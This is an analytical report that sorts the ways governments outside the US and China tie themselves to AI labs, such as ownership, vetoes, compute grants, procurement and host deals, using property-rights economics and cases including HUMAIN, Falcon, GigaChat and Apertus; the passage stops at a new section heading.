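# How states outside the United States and China are tied to AI labs: a typology

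## The labs, the states and the terms used

Governments around the world have tied themselves to the organisations that build large AI models. Some own such an organisation outright. Others hold a few of its shares, pay for its computers, buy its products, shape the rules it works under, or sign an agreement with a foreign one. The influence a government gains varies widely and does not always depend on how much it spends. A ministry may pay for a lab's computers and have no say over the finished model, or it may be able to block a lab's sale without having put in any money. It helps to sort the cases by who ultimately decides what happens to a trained model and who decides what the lab works on next.

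### Labs, weights and open weights

An AI lab is an organisation that trains its own large AI models. It can be a company, a public institute, or a unit of a larger group such as a phone operator. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "AI developer" for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI. A contractor that adapts a finished foreign model to the local language is a developer by that definition, but not a lab.

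Nearly all of today's large models are neural networks, which consist of simple calculating units connected in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the lab feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. By the end, the weights contain everything the model has learned. They are stored as files, and it matters who holds copies because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the lab's permission.

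Most commercial labs keep their weights private. Customers send requests to the lab's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The lab can monitor how people use the model, fix it for everyone at once, or turn it off.

Other labs publish open weights, which anyone can download. A ministry, a university or a rival company can then run the model on its own machines, keep its data in-house, and retrain the model for its own purposes, including removing the safeguards. Publication can't be undone, because websites that host models can delete their own copies but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, not the copies that people have already saved elsewhere. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most labs that publish weights keep back the training data and code, and some attach licences that restrict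 use.

The difference had practical consequences in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, an American lab, to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers in order to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford FSI, an international affairs institute at Stanford University, describes a foreign reaction that focused less on the dangers of the models than on an American "kill switch". Weights already stored on servers in other countries have no such switch.

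### Why so few can train large models

Training takes computing power, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the buildings, electricity and software needed to run them. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model that somebody else has trained, called fine-tuning, costs a small fraction of that.

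A.X K1, a model from a South Korean consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom, is an example of a well-funded effort outside the United States and China. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an online database from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the model. SK Telecom trained it from scratch over about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, which it bought itself. That is a serious undertaking for one company, but it involved far fewer than tens of thousands of chips.

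AI chips are very unevenly spread. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. CNAS puts the two countries' combined share at 90 percent, based on an older Epoch study of large chip clusters. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even a rich government cannot simply build its own supply, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

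A lab in Paris, Seoul or Bengaluru needs computing power, and whoever supplies it has leverage over the lab. The supplier is sometimes the lab's own government, but often an American cloud company.

### The states covered

The typology covers every state except the United States and China, and includes the European Union where it acts for its members. It leaves out the United States and China because they already have the labs that everyone else depends on and must work out how to govern them, while other governments are seeking influence over an industry that is mostly elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments still matter as home governments, meaning governments whose law binds a lab's parent company, as in the order to Anthropic.

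Policy writers often call the remaining countries "middle powers". Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the phrase in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops. The set covered here is slightly wider because it also includes countries that aim for only one modest project.

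### Sovereign AI, and how much of it there is

Most of these governments say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI that the country can build, run or control without depending on foreigners. No country has this in the literal sense, since even the United States relies on chips from Taiwan. Researchers therefore tend to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies that strengthen a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI, and explicitly distinguishes it from self-sufficiency.

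Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, go as far as writing the idea down as a formula. They score a country between 0 and 1 on data (*D*), compute (*C*), control over models (*M*) and the fit of its AI with local languages and values (*N*), and then add the scores up:

$$S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N$$

The multipliers sum to 1 and represent a government's priorities. The score for models depends partly on the product of the scores for data and compute, so chips add less to a country's control over models if it has little training data, and data adds less if it has few chips. The formula is a sensible aid to dividing a budget, but it has no term for who inside the country makes the decisions. A state could score well on all four counts even if a private company held all the model weights and chose every project.

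The best source for scale is the CNAS index, which lists government-backed projects worldwide, excluding the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published in August, counts 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Forty-one of them date from the first half of 2026. Forty percent of the countries back just one project.

Infrastructure, such as data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers access to chips, makes up 59 percent of the projects. Models make up 32 percent and datasets 9 percent. Investment is more concentrated by country than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, though that total combines money already spent with money that governments have only announced.

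Most of the model projects that disclose a starting point are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of these foreign bases are American. Meta's Llama is used in 14 of the 25 projects that name a base. Chinese models were nearly absent before 2025 but are now used in projects in six countries. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that K2-Think, a flagship model from the United Arab Emirates, is based on Qwen 2.5 from China's Alibaba.

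Building on an open base creates a milder dependence than relying on an API, because no one abroad can switch the base off. Some dependence remains, because the foreign lab decides whether there will be a next version and whether it will be open. Chavez, who co-wrote the index, notes that both Meta and Alibaba have signalled a more closed approach.

More governments are backing models trained from scratch because they fear losing access. CNAS puts these at about 40 percent of all model projects, a new high. The database itself lists 21 among roughly 63 model projects, or about a third, so the 40 percent figure may exclude projects of unknown origin. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. They can still be good enough for a particular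 job. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

Most governments behind sovereign model projects have not insisted on exclusive possession of the weights, either. In data from January 2026, Chavez found that 43 of 50 such projects had released their weights in some open form or had announced that they would.

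CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes a project only if it meets three tests. First, the project must have material government support, shown by both a document (a law, a contract, a memorandum) and a contribution such as money, land or chips. Second, it must have an explicit national purpose related to security, the economy, or language and culture. Third, it must involve real AI infrastructure, models or data. If the budget is disclosed, this test also requires at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. If it isn't, the researchers judge by the project's scale. Projects from before December 2022 count only if they have had new AI investment since then.

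The index deliberately omits pure regulation, government purchases of off-the-shelf AI, and partnerships that exist only in a press release. It counts projects, whether or not they tie a state to a lab. It therefore includes a supercomputer in Kraków that serves Polish scientists and involves no lab, but leaves out a public shareholding in a lab if no cluster, model or dataset is attached. The 184 projects show how much governments are doing and how much of it depends on foreign technology, but not how many labs answer to a state or on what terms.

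### Seven forms of tie

The ties between states and labs outside the United States and China fall into seven forms.

1. The state owns the lab, as Saudi Arabia does, through its sovereign wealth fund, with the Arabic-language AI company HUMAIN.
2. A ruling family controls the holding company above the lab, as in Abu Dhabi, where a brother of the country's president chairs the technology group G42.
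3. The state holds a minority of the lab's shares, or a special share that carries a veto and little or no financial value; France's public investment bank, for instance, has a small stake in the Paris lab Mistral.
4. The state pays for some of the lab's computing power, as India does for Sarvam AI and others under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about $1.14 billion.
5. The state prefers the lab when it buys AI, as the French armed forces ministry did when it signed a framework agreement with Mistral.
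6. The state softens the rules for the lab, or uses them to put pressure on it; in 2023 France and Germany argued for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, a position that suited Mistral.
7. The government of a country where a foreign lab operates, sells or builds (the host government) makes a partnership with that lab, as in Abu Dhabi, the site of a Stargate data centre planned with the American lab OpenAI.

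These forms differ in their lever, the particular thing a state can grant, withhold or forbid. Sorting by country, roughly as Singh and Sengupta do when they contrast the "state-led" Saudi and Emirati approaches with a market-driven approach led by private firms, works well enough for comparing national strategies but badly for a country like France, which is a shareholder in Mistral, a customer of Mistral and an advocate for Mistral in Brussels. Each position gives France a different kind of influence, and each could end without the others. For example, the public bank could sell its shares and the armed forces would still have their contract. Mistral therefore appears under three forms, and the United Arab Emirates under at least two, as the home of G42 and as the host of OpenAI.

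## Control over weights and research direction

The party that controls a lab's weights may not be the one that sets its research direction, meaning which models to train, for what purposes, and how to use people and computing power. This makes France's three positions towards Mistral hard to rank by control. Comparing the forms therefore requires recording control over weights and control over research direction separately.

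### Decisions about weights

Control over weights consists of four decisions. Custody concerns who holds copies of the files, on whose machines, and which staff can open them. Release is the decision to publish the weights. Sale or transfer moves them to a new holder, either because the lab hands over a copy or because a buyer takes over the whole company. Cutting off ends access for people who use the model through the lab's servers.

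Different parties can control access to a lab's models and the sale of the lab itself. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 concerned cutting off access to its models, which the company kept. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes how Chinese authorities blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up of Chinese origin incorporated in Singapore, and ordered the companies to unwind the deal. In 2014, Google bought the British lab DeepMind for more than $500 million. Chatham House now considers that sale a major strategic loss for Britain and advises governments to set up investment reviews that can block such purchases.

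Releasing a model's weights largely settles the other three decisions, because nobody can recall published weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts nuclear capability with weights, which can spread around the world within hours. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Can Say No?* that control over irreversible decisions exists only if somebody can prevent or limit them beforehand. A government that wants a say over an open model therefore needs it before the weights are published.

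### Decisions about research

A state or an owner can steer a lab's research in several ways, some much more visible than others. It can set the budget, which determines how many people and chips the lab has and often what the lab may use them for. It can appoint a new head, who may then change a programme without anyone issuing an instruction. Most directly, it can choose the lab's projects, for example by specifying a language, a model size or a military use.

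The last way a state can steer a lab's research is through the tests the lab must pass, even when these look like quality control. If a ministry will renew a lab's computing time only when its next model reaches a certain score in Tamil, the lab will move people and data to Tamil without being ordered to. A safety test works in the same way if failing it delays a release.

Someone who can only approve the finished model acts late in the process. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, made after others have chosen which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

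### Who decides what the contract leaves out

States influence labs largely through contracts and shares, and economists have a precise way to assess how much control each gives. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every situation. A contract grants the specific rights it lists. The right to decide everything else is the residual right of control, and Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding that right. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher then wants more and the contract has no clause on reprints, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them.

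Hart's Nobel lecture, published as *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives an example with more at stake. A power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. The mine's owner can now charge a great deal to switch to low-ash coal, because the plant has no good alternative supplier. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, he could have ordered low-ash coal and dismissed a manager who refused to dig it.

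A ministry that contracts with a lab is in a similar position to the power plant that contracts with a mine. The ministry pays for a model of a given size, in the national language, by a given date. But the contract may well leave the lab's owners to decide whether to train a successor on the same data and sell it abroad, or whether to drop a safety test the following year.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership solely as the power to exclude other people from an asset. An owner can dismiss one employee and keep everything else, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A ministry that is only a customer and distrusts a lab's chief scientist must therefore accept the scientist or stop using the lab. The paper also separates control from the right to profits. The two often go together, but a state fund could be entitled to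 a fifth of a lab's profits without having any votes.

The power to exclude also affects what people choose to work on, even if nobody gives an order. Hart and Moore show this with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht. For a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. They bargain only after the chef has learned it, and everyone whose consent is necessary gets an equal share. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon. If the tycoon owns it, the chef needs only the tycoon, since other skippers are easy to find. The chef's share in the two cases is

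$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 240 = 80 < 100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times 240 = 120 > 100$$

so the chef learns the cuisine only in the second case. A national supercomputer can play the part of the yacht. Researchers wondering whether to spend a year on speech recognition for a small language have more reason to do it if the ministry that wants the result also owns the machine. If the machine belongs to a cloud company, and there is no other to be had, that company can claim a share of the gains.

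Some limits of this theory matter a good deal for AI. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that ownership is never absolute. For example, a firm may need its lender's permission to sell a machine it has pledged as collateral. A bigger problem is that an owner may depend on particular people. Hart notes that buying the mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could still demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal. A state that owns a lab's weights, chips and buildings is in the same position if a dozen researchers can leave together.

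Control can also depend on events. Hart cites research by Kaplan and Strömberg on venture capital contracts, which often give the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. A state that invests in a lab on such terms might have little say until the lab does badly, and then gain full control.

Hart also acknowledges a gap in the theory's foundations. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational parties could write elaborate procedures into a contract that would make ownership unnecessary. Hart knows of no real contract that does so and concludes that people are not fully rational. The gap is a problem for a theory meant to predict who will own what, but it matters much less here, where the theory is used to identify who decides matters that a contract between a state and a lab doesn't cover.

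### Ordering and blocking

Owners can both order and block, but many states can only block. Hart and Moore's notation makes the difference exact. Let *S* be any group of people acting together and α(*S*) the set of assets that the group controls. Person *i* owns asset *a* if

$$a \in \alpha(S) \iff i \in S$$

which means that every group with *i* in it controls the asset and no other group does. Person *i* has only a veto if the arrow runs one way:

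$$a \in \alpha(S) \implies i \in S$$

Nobody can control the asset without *i*, but *i* may not be able to do anything with it alone. A special share usually puts a state in this position, as does a law that requires foreign buyers to get a minister's consent. The minister can block a lab's sale to an American company, but cannot use that law to make the lab train a medical model.

A government can use its veto over a lab's sale to bargain for some influence over research, so the two kinds of control are less distinct in practice than on paper. If the founders badly want to sell, for example, the government can make its consent conditional on a promise to keep the research team in the country for five years. The veto gives it very little leverage if nobody wants to buy the lab.

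A state's power to give orders can also discourage new ideas. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on prisons, where contracts tend to be weakest on the use of force and the quality of staff. A government that owns the prison can forbid the warden to hire cheap, unqualified guards, while a private contractor is free to hire them. But a private warden also has more reason to look for better methods, because an employee needs permission to try an idea and may not benefit from it. Weaker incentives to innovate are a serious drawback for a lab, whose main output is new ideas, and give a state some reason to accept less control than it could afford to buy.

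### The end state

An end state specifies who has the final say over a lab's weights and who has the final say over its research direction. The labels below are working terms for this comparison, not standard terms from law or economics.

| Value | Over the weights | Over the research direction |
|---|---|---|
| State direction | The state can order the lab to publish, withhold, hand over or switch off a model | The state can set the research programme |
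| State veto | The state can block a sale, move or transfer but cannot order one | The state can forbid a line of work but cannot order one |
| Conditional support | The company decides, within conditions on money, computing power or contracts | The company chooses its projects, some of them to meet such conditions |
| Company control | The company's owners and managers decide | The company's owners and managers decide |
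| Foreign control | A foreign company or its home government decides | A foreign company or its home government decides |
| Open release | Anyone with a copy decides about that copy | Not applicable |

Open release applies only to weights. A lab can publish its research plan, but someone still has to decide whether to follow it.

For these labels, a power counts only if the state can use it under the laws and contracts already in force. Nearly any government could in principle pass a law and seize a lab, so without this restriction nearly every lab in the world would be classed as under state direction.

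A lab can be under foreign control even when it is on a state's own territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's "sovereign AI" contracts with the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in countries that had their own governments. The paper draws on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who distinguishes between effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, control over borders, and recognition by other states. A country can have a data centre on its territory, under its own police and planning laws, and still fail to exclude an outside power from the decisions made inside it. Yew and colleagues concede that the comparison is weak in one respect, because oil companies came to buy a resource, while AI companies present themselves as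 supplying one.

### Four questions for every form

Control over a lab's weights and research direction is hard to determine directly from a press release or a shareholder register. Four narrower questions are easier to answer, and the answer to each is an identifiable person or body.

1. Who can copy the weights?
2. Who can stop a transfer?
3. Who can replace the head of the lab?
4. Who can change the research plan?

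The question about copying covers custody and much of cutting off. Its answer should distinguish people who are able to copy the files from people who are entitled to, since a technician at a computing centre may be able to copy them without having the right to. The question about transfers covers sales and also publication, which is a transfer to everybody. The other two questions cover research. Whoever can replace a lab's head can usually change its research plan by choosing someone who agrees with them. The reverse doesn't hold, since a funder may be able to redirect half a lab's work through its grants without having any say in who runs it.

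Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a comparable test for anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI. They ask who inside an organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Each answer must contain a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The last requirement is useful here too, because one veto that a government has used is better evidence of control than several that exist only in company statutes.

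They, however, want to know whether anyone can stop a dangerous system, and for that purpose a private safety officer would do as well as a minister. The four questions above are about whether the person who decides is in the government, in the company or abroad.

### The test on an invented lab

Tern is an imaginary lab. The state owns 10 percent of it in ordinary shares, the founder owns 60 percent, and a private fund owns 30 percent. Tern trains on a state-owned computer, under a grant that requires one model in the national language each year. It publishes all its weights.

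During training and in the weeks before publication, Tern's engineers can copy the weights, and perhaps the staff of the computing centre can too. This gives the state some practical access for a short time, but no right to use it. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them.

The founder, as majority owner, can stop the transfer of a model before it is published, but nobody can afterwards. The state owns the machine and could lock Tern out of it, which might delay a release, but the grant gives the state no claim to the model.

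Who can replace the head? Here the 10 percent stake ought to matter, and it doesn't. Hart and Moore write majority rule as a condition on shares: a group controls the company if its members' shares σ(*i*) add up to more than half,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \sigma(i) > 0.5$$

The founder can meet the condition alone, and no combination of other shareholders can, so the state's votes never change a result. Suppose instead that two founders hold 45 percent each, the state holds 10 percent, and the founders have fallen out. Any two of the three shareholders now make a majority, so the state has as much voting power as either founder and can decide which of them runs the lab. One therefore cannot judge a state's influence from the size of its stake without knowing who holds the other shares.

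Several minority stakes can also add up to state control. *Leviathan in Business* (Musacchio and Lazzarini 2012) describes how this happened at Vale, a Brazilian mining company that the government partly privatised in 1997. Brazil's development bank and the pension funds of state companies each held a minority stake, but together they held more than half of the controlling shares. In 2009 President Lula publicly pressed Vale to invest in local steel mills and buy Brazilian ships. The private shareholders eventually gave in to government pressure, and in April 2011 the board dismissed the chief executive, Roger Agnelli. Vale looked like a private company if each stake was considered separately, and many investors regarded it as one.

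Tern's founder can change its research plan within the terms of the grant. How much those terms constrain Tern depends on its alternatives. If Tern can rent chips elsewhere at a price it can afford, it can refuse the next grant and drop the national-language model. If it can't, it depends on the state for chips, and the state can ask for more at each renewal.

Tern's end state is therefore open release over the weights and conditional support over the research direction. The computer produced the conditional support, and the shareholding contributed nothing. Small changes in the facts move the answers:

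- If Tern stops publishing, its new weights fall under company control, although the old ones stay open.
- If the state then acquires a special share that lets it refuse a takeover, state veto replaces company control over the new weights, and the research direction stays as it was.
- If an American company instead buys the founder's 60 percent, with no special share in the way, the new weights come under foreign control. So does the research direction, unless the new owner still needs the state's computer.

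An end state thus belongs to a particular model at a particular date, and one lab can have several.

### How earlier typologies sort states and firms

Existing typologies mostly sort countries. Chatham House describes four strategies for middle powers. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. They can align with a superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States. They can share resources, as European Union members do with supercomputers, or hedge among several suppliers, as Japan does. This typology is useful to a foreign ministry choosing its allies but of little use for understanding labs. Chatham House groups Mistral and the Canadian lab Cohere together as companies with substantial backing from their home governments, but doesn't explain what the backing entitles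 those governments to decide.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University classifies states' efforts to have their own AI by motive (national interest, technological sovereignty or soft power) and by the technical layer they seek to control (chips, data centres, models or applications). CSET calls the usual result "partial sovereignty", a useful term for cases such as India, which builds its own language models on American chips and cloud services. The framework is good at showing where a state depends on foreign suppliers. Within the model layer, however, CSET lists Sarvam AI, a private company, alongside the government-backed BharatGen and does not examine whether the Indian state has the same powers over both.

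García-Herrero and Dutta instead classify states by the source of their power. A state can be sovereign through production, by building the technology, or through governance, by writing rules that others must follow. They score seven economies on eleven layers of production and seven levers of governance, and find that those strongest in one tend to be weak in the other. The European Union has rules without infrastructure, and Taiwan is the reverse. They propose that states pool enough computing power to survive a cut-off and negotiate renewed access. This is a sensible answer to foreign control, but it leaves open who inside the coalition would command a lab.

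Work on older industries deals more directly with the relation between a state and a firm. In *Embedded Autonomy*, Evans (1995) studied how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s, and argued that we should ask what kind of intervention a state makes rather than how much it intervenes. Evans distinguishes four roles. As custodian, the state restrains private firms through regulation, and as demiurge, it produces the goods itself. As midwife, it helps new private firms start, using protection and subsidies, and in the role of husbandry, it continues to support them once they face global competition. Most of the seven forms fit one of these roles. A computing grant, for example, counts as midwifery if the lab is new and husbandry if it is established. But the roles describe what a state does for an industry, and states in the same role may hold very different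 rights over a firm. One midwife may keep a veto over the sale of the firm it helped to start, while another keeps no rights at all.

Musacchio and Lazzarini come closest, because they ask what a state gets inside a company in return for its money. They distinguish the state as majority investor from the state as minority investor, a category that includes loans from development banks as well as shares. Majority ownership gives a state the most capacity to pursue social goals, but it leaves managers with confused aims and little pressure to perform. Minority investment gives the state less of that capacity and causes fewer of those management problems. In their assessment, though, it is the most open to cronyism, since many private owners can compete for favours. Their evidence includes Brazil, where the development bank's lending depended on whether firms had donated to winning political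 candidates and had no consistent effect on how much those firms invested. Their later book, *Reinventing State Capitalism*, adds the state as entrepreneur, which runs companies as an extension of the bureaucracy.

Their scheme covers capital, so it is of little use for describing a state that is only a customer, a regulator or the host of a foreign lab. They also assume that a company's main asset stays where the company is. Brazil's stake in Vale gave it influence over mines, which nobody could copy, but a state with the same stake in a lab may find that copies of the lab's best model are already on servers in forty countries.

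## Outright state ownership

A state owns a lab outright when, directly or through a public body, it holds a majority of the lab's voting shares or runs the lab as a public institute. It can then direct the lab without first winning the support of several public shareholders, as Brazil had to at Vale. A large grant doesn't make a lab state-owned, because the lab still decides whatever the grant leaves open. A ruling family's own holding doesn't either, because the family would keep the shares if it left office.

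Three kinds of lab fit the definition: companies owned by a sovereign wealth fund (a state's investment fund), research institutes run by a government, and listed companies in which the state holds most of the shares. The Swiss universities that have built an AI model are arguably a fourth kind, though they fit the definition less clearly.

### HUMAIN, owned by a sovereign wealth fund

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is worth about $900 billion, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). In May 2025 it launched HUMAIN, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister and chairman of PIF. HUMAIN's tasks range from running data centres and buying hardware to offering an Arabic language model, according to *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (PIF, 2025). PIF later moved an older state firm, the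 Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into HUMAIN (Wamda, 2025). The prince's role invites comparison with G42 in Abu Dhabi, but a public fund owns HUMAIN's shares and would still own them under another chairman.

In November 2026, the oil company Aramco took 49 percent of HUMAIN and PIF kept 51 percent, as Abdel Azim reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Aramco is paying HUMAIN the $2.6 billion during 2026 and adding its own computing and AI assets. The deal brought in very little private ownership, because outside investors hold only about 2.5 percent of Aramco and so indirectly own little more than 1 percent of HUMAIN.

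A stock exchange listing would matter more. Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, told a conference in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports no definite timetable or size. Suppose HUMAIN sells new shares amounting to a fraction *x* of the enlarged company, and neither present shareholder buys any. PIF loses its majority once

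$$0.51\,(1-x) < 0.5 \iff x > \tfrac{1}{51} \approx 0.02$$

A share issue of just over 2 percent would be enough to end PIF's majority. HUMAIN would remain state-owned, because PIF and Aramco together would keep a majority until new investors held half the company. But control would depend on two public bodies voting the same way, as it did at Vale.

HUMAIN needs outside money because data centres are expensive. Amin told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that the industry spends $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. HUMAIN's plan for 3 gigawatts by 2030 would therefore cost $33 billion to $36 billion, and Aramco's cash covers less than a tenth of that. Amin wants shareholders to supply 30 percent of the financing and third parties 70 percent, and says the American investment firm Blackstone has committed $3 billion. The state's National Infrastructure Fund also agreed in November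 to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million, more than half of it for power connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Models are a smaller part of the business. HUMAIN's own model is ALLaM, an Arabic-first language model that the Saudi data and AI authority started before HUMAIN existed. Amin says that ALLaM took about 4,000 chips, compared with hundreds of thousands at OpenAI, and describes it largely as a way for his team to learn. For now he relies on other labs' open weights to guarantee sovereignty. The American lab Reflection AI is helping HUMAIN improve ALLaM. In September 2026 HUMAIN presented humain-m3, an Arabic model that it had commissioned from the Chinese lab MiniMax (HUMAIN, 2026). HUMAIN has also promised that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters will be available in the kingdom in December (Alhamawi, *HUMAIN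 CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, 2026).

The agreement with Mistral, announced on 24 August 2026, goes further than a purchase. Mistral and HUMAIN say they will jointly develop models, beginning with cybersecurity and voice, and plan frontier models that perform strongly in Arabic. They value the collaboration in the hundreds of millions of euros. Much of the agreement is tentative. Mistral will "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres, and both companies warn that later commercial agreements could change the results. The companies did not specify in the announcement who will hold the weights of the joint models or who may publish them. When a power plant bought coal, ownership of the mine settled whatever the contract left out, but Mistral and HUMAIN have not publicly settled who will own the joint models.

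HUMAIN also invested $3 billion in a foreign lab, xAI, which makes the Grok models, shortly before SpaceX acquired it. HUMAIN says its stake then became SpaceX shares. As a minority shareholder, it can profit from Grok but makes no decisions about Grok's weights. Its planned venture fund, which Amin has put at $10 billion or more, may give it slightly more influence. Hancock reports that the fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employing people in the country.

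The answers to the four questions differ by model. HUMAIN's staff can copy ALLaM. MiniMax developed humain-m3, so it must have had that model's files during training, whatever its contract with HUMAIN allows it to keep. PIF has enough votes to block a sale of HUMAIN or replace Amin, unless a shareholder agreement gives Aramco a say in such decisions. PIF can also change the research plan, but only for work that HUMAIN does itself. It cannot order MiniMax or Mistral to do anything outside their contracts with HUMAIN.

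### The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which the emirate's government set up in 2020. TII's chief executive answers to the council. Because TII has no shareholders, the council can replace the chief executive and change the research plan without a shareholder vote. Besides AI, TII works on fields including cryptography, quantum computing and robotics, so the council can also steer AI research by dividing the budget differently among them.

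TII's language models, called Falcon, became known because it published their weights. It has changed the terms several times:

- In May 2023 it released Falcon 40B, a model with 40 billion parameters, under a licence that asked commercial users for 10 percent of revenue above $1 million. Within days it dropped the royalty and moved to Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits nearly any use.
- In September 2023 it released the much larger Falcon 180B under its own licence, which let companies use the model in their products but required TII's permission to sell access to it as a hosted service.
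- Later Falcon models came with a licence based on Apache 2.0 and a policy on acceptable use.

Anyone can copy these weights. TII and the council can stop a transfer before a release, but afterwards they can only enforce a licence. If a cloud company hosts Falcon 180B without permission, Abu Dhabi has at most a legal claim against it.

Publicly owned labs can differ in how much they release, even within one emirate. A separate Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, released six models with their training data and code in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Outsiders can therefore inspect how IFM built the models, which they couldn't do with the weights alone.

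### Sberbank, a listed bank with a state majority

Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, develops a family of language models called GigaChat. The state owns 50 percent of the bank plus one share, a stake the finance ministry acquired from the central bank in 2020 through the National Wealth Fund. The bank's shares trade in Moscow. Anton Siluanov, the finance minister, became chair of the supervisory board in 2020.

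The state owns one share more than half, so it can win ordinary votes and decide who runs the bank. But Russian law requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change the bank's statutes. Private shareholders also have an interest in GigaChat, because they would bear nearly half the loss if the state took a valuable model from the bank without paying for it. They could argue this in court, though a Russian court seems unlikely to side with them against the Kremlin.

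GigaChat is a small part of Sberbank, a very large bank. The executives who run the lab answer to German Gref, the bank's chief executive since 2007, and a minister who wants a different research plan would normally have to go through him. Anyone can copy the published weights, which since November 2025 have included a 702-billion-parameter version under the permissive MIT licence, and the bank's engineers can also copy the unpublished ones.

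### Apertus, the hard case

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is part of ETH Zurich. They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license, and openly documented the training data and code. The canton of Ticino adapted the model for translation.

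The Swiss state's formal position is strong. It pays for the universities and the supercomputer. The Federal Council, the national government, appoints the presidents of both universities on the proposal of their governing board and sets four-year goals for them. But the federal law on the two institutions guarantees freedom of research, so a minister cannot tell a professor at EPFL, for example, which model to train.

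Apertus meets the definition of state ownership, since public institutes built it and the state runs them. But the law lets the people inside those institutes make many of the decisions an owner usually would. CNAS presents Apertus as an example of a country accepting weaker capability in return for domestic control, which is accurate as long as "domestic" doesn't mean "governmental". The researchers decided to publish, and any of them could have copied the weights beforehand. Parliament could cut the universities' budget, but that would also affect people in other fields, such as chemists and architects.

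The developers keep only limited control over the model after release. They offer a filter that removes personal data from its output and advise users to download an updated version every six months, but both are optional.

### What owners can order and what they have ordered

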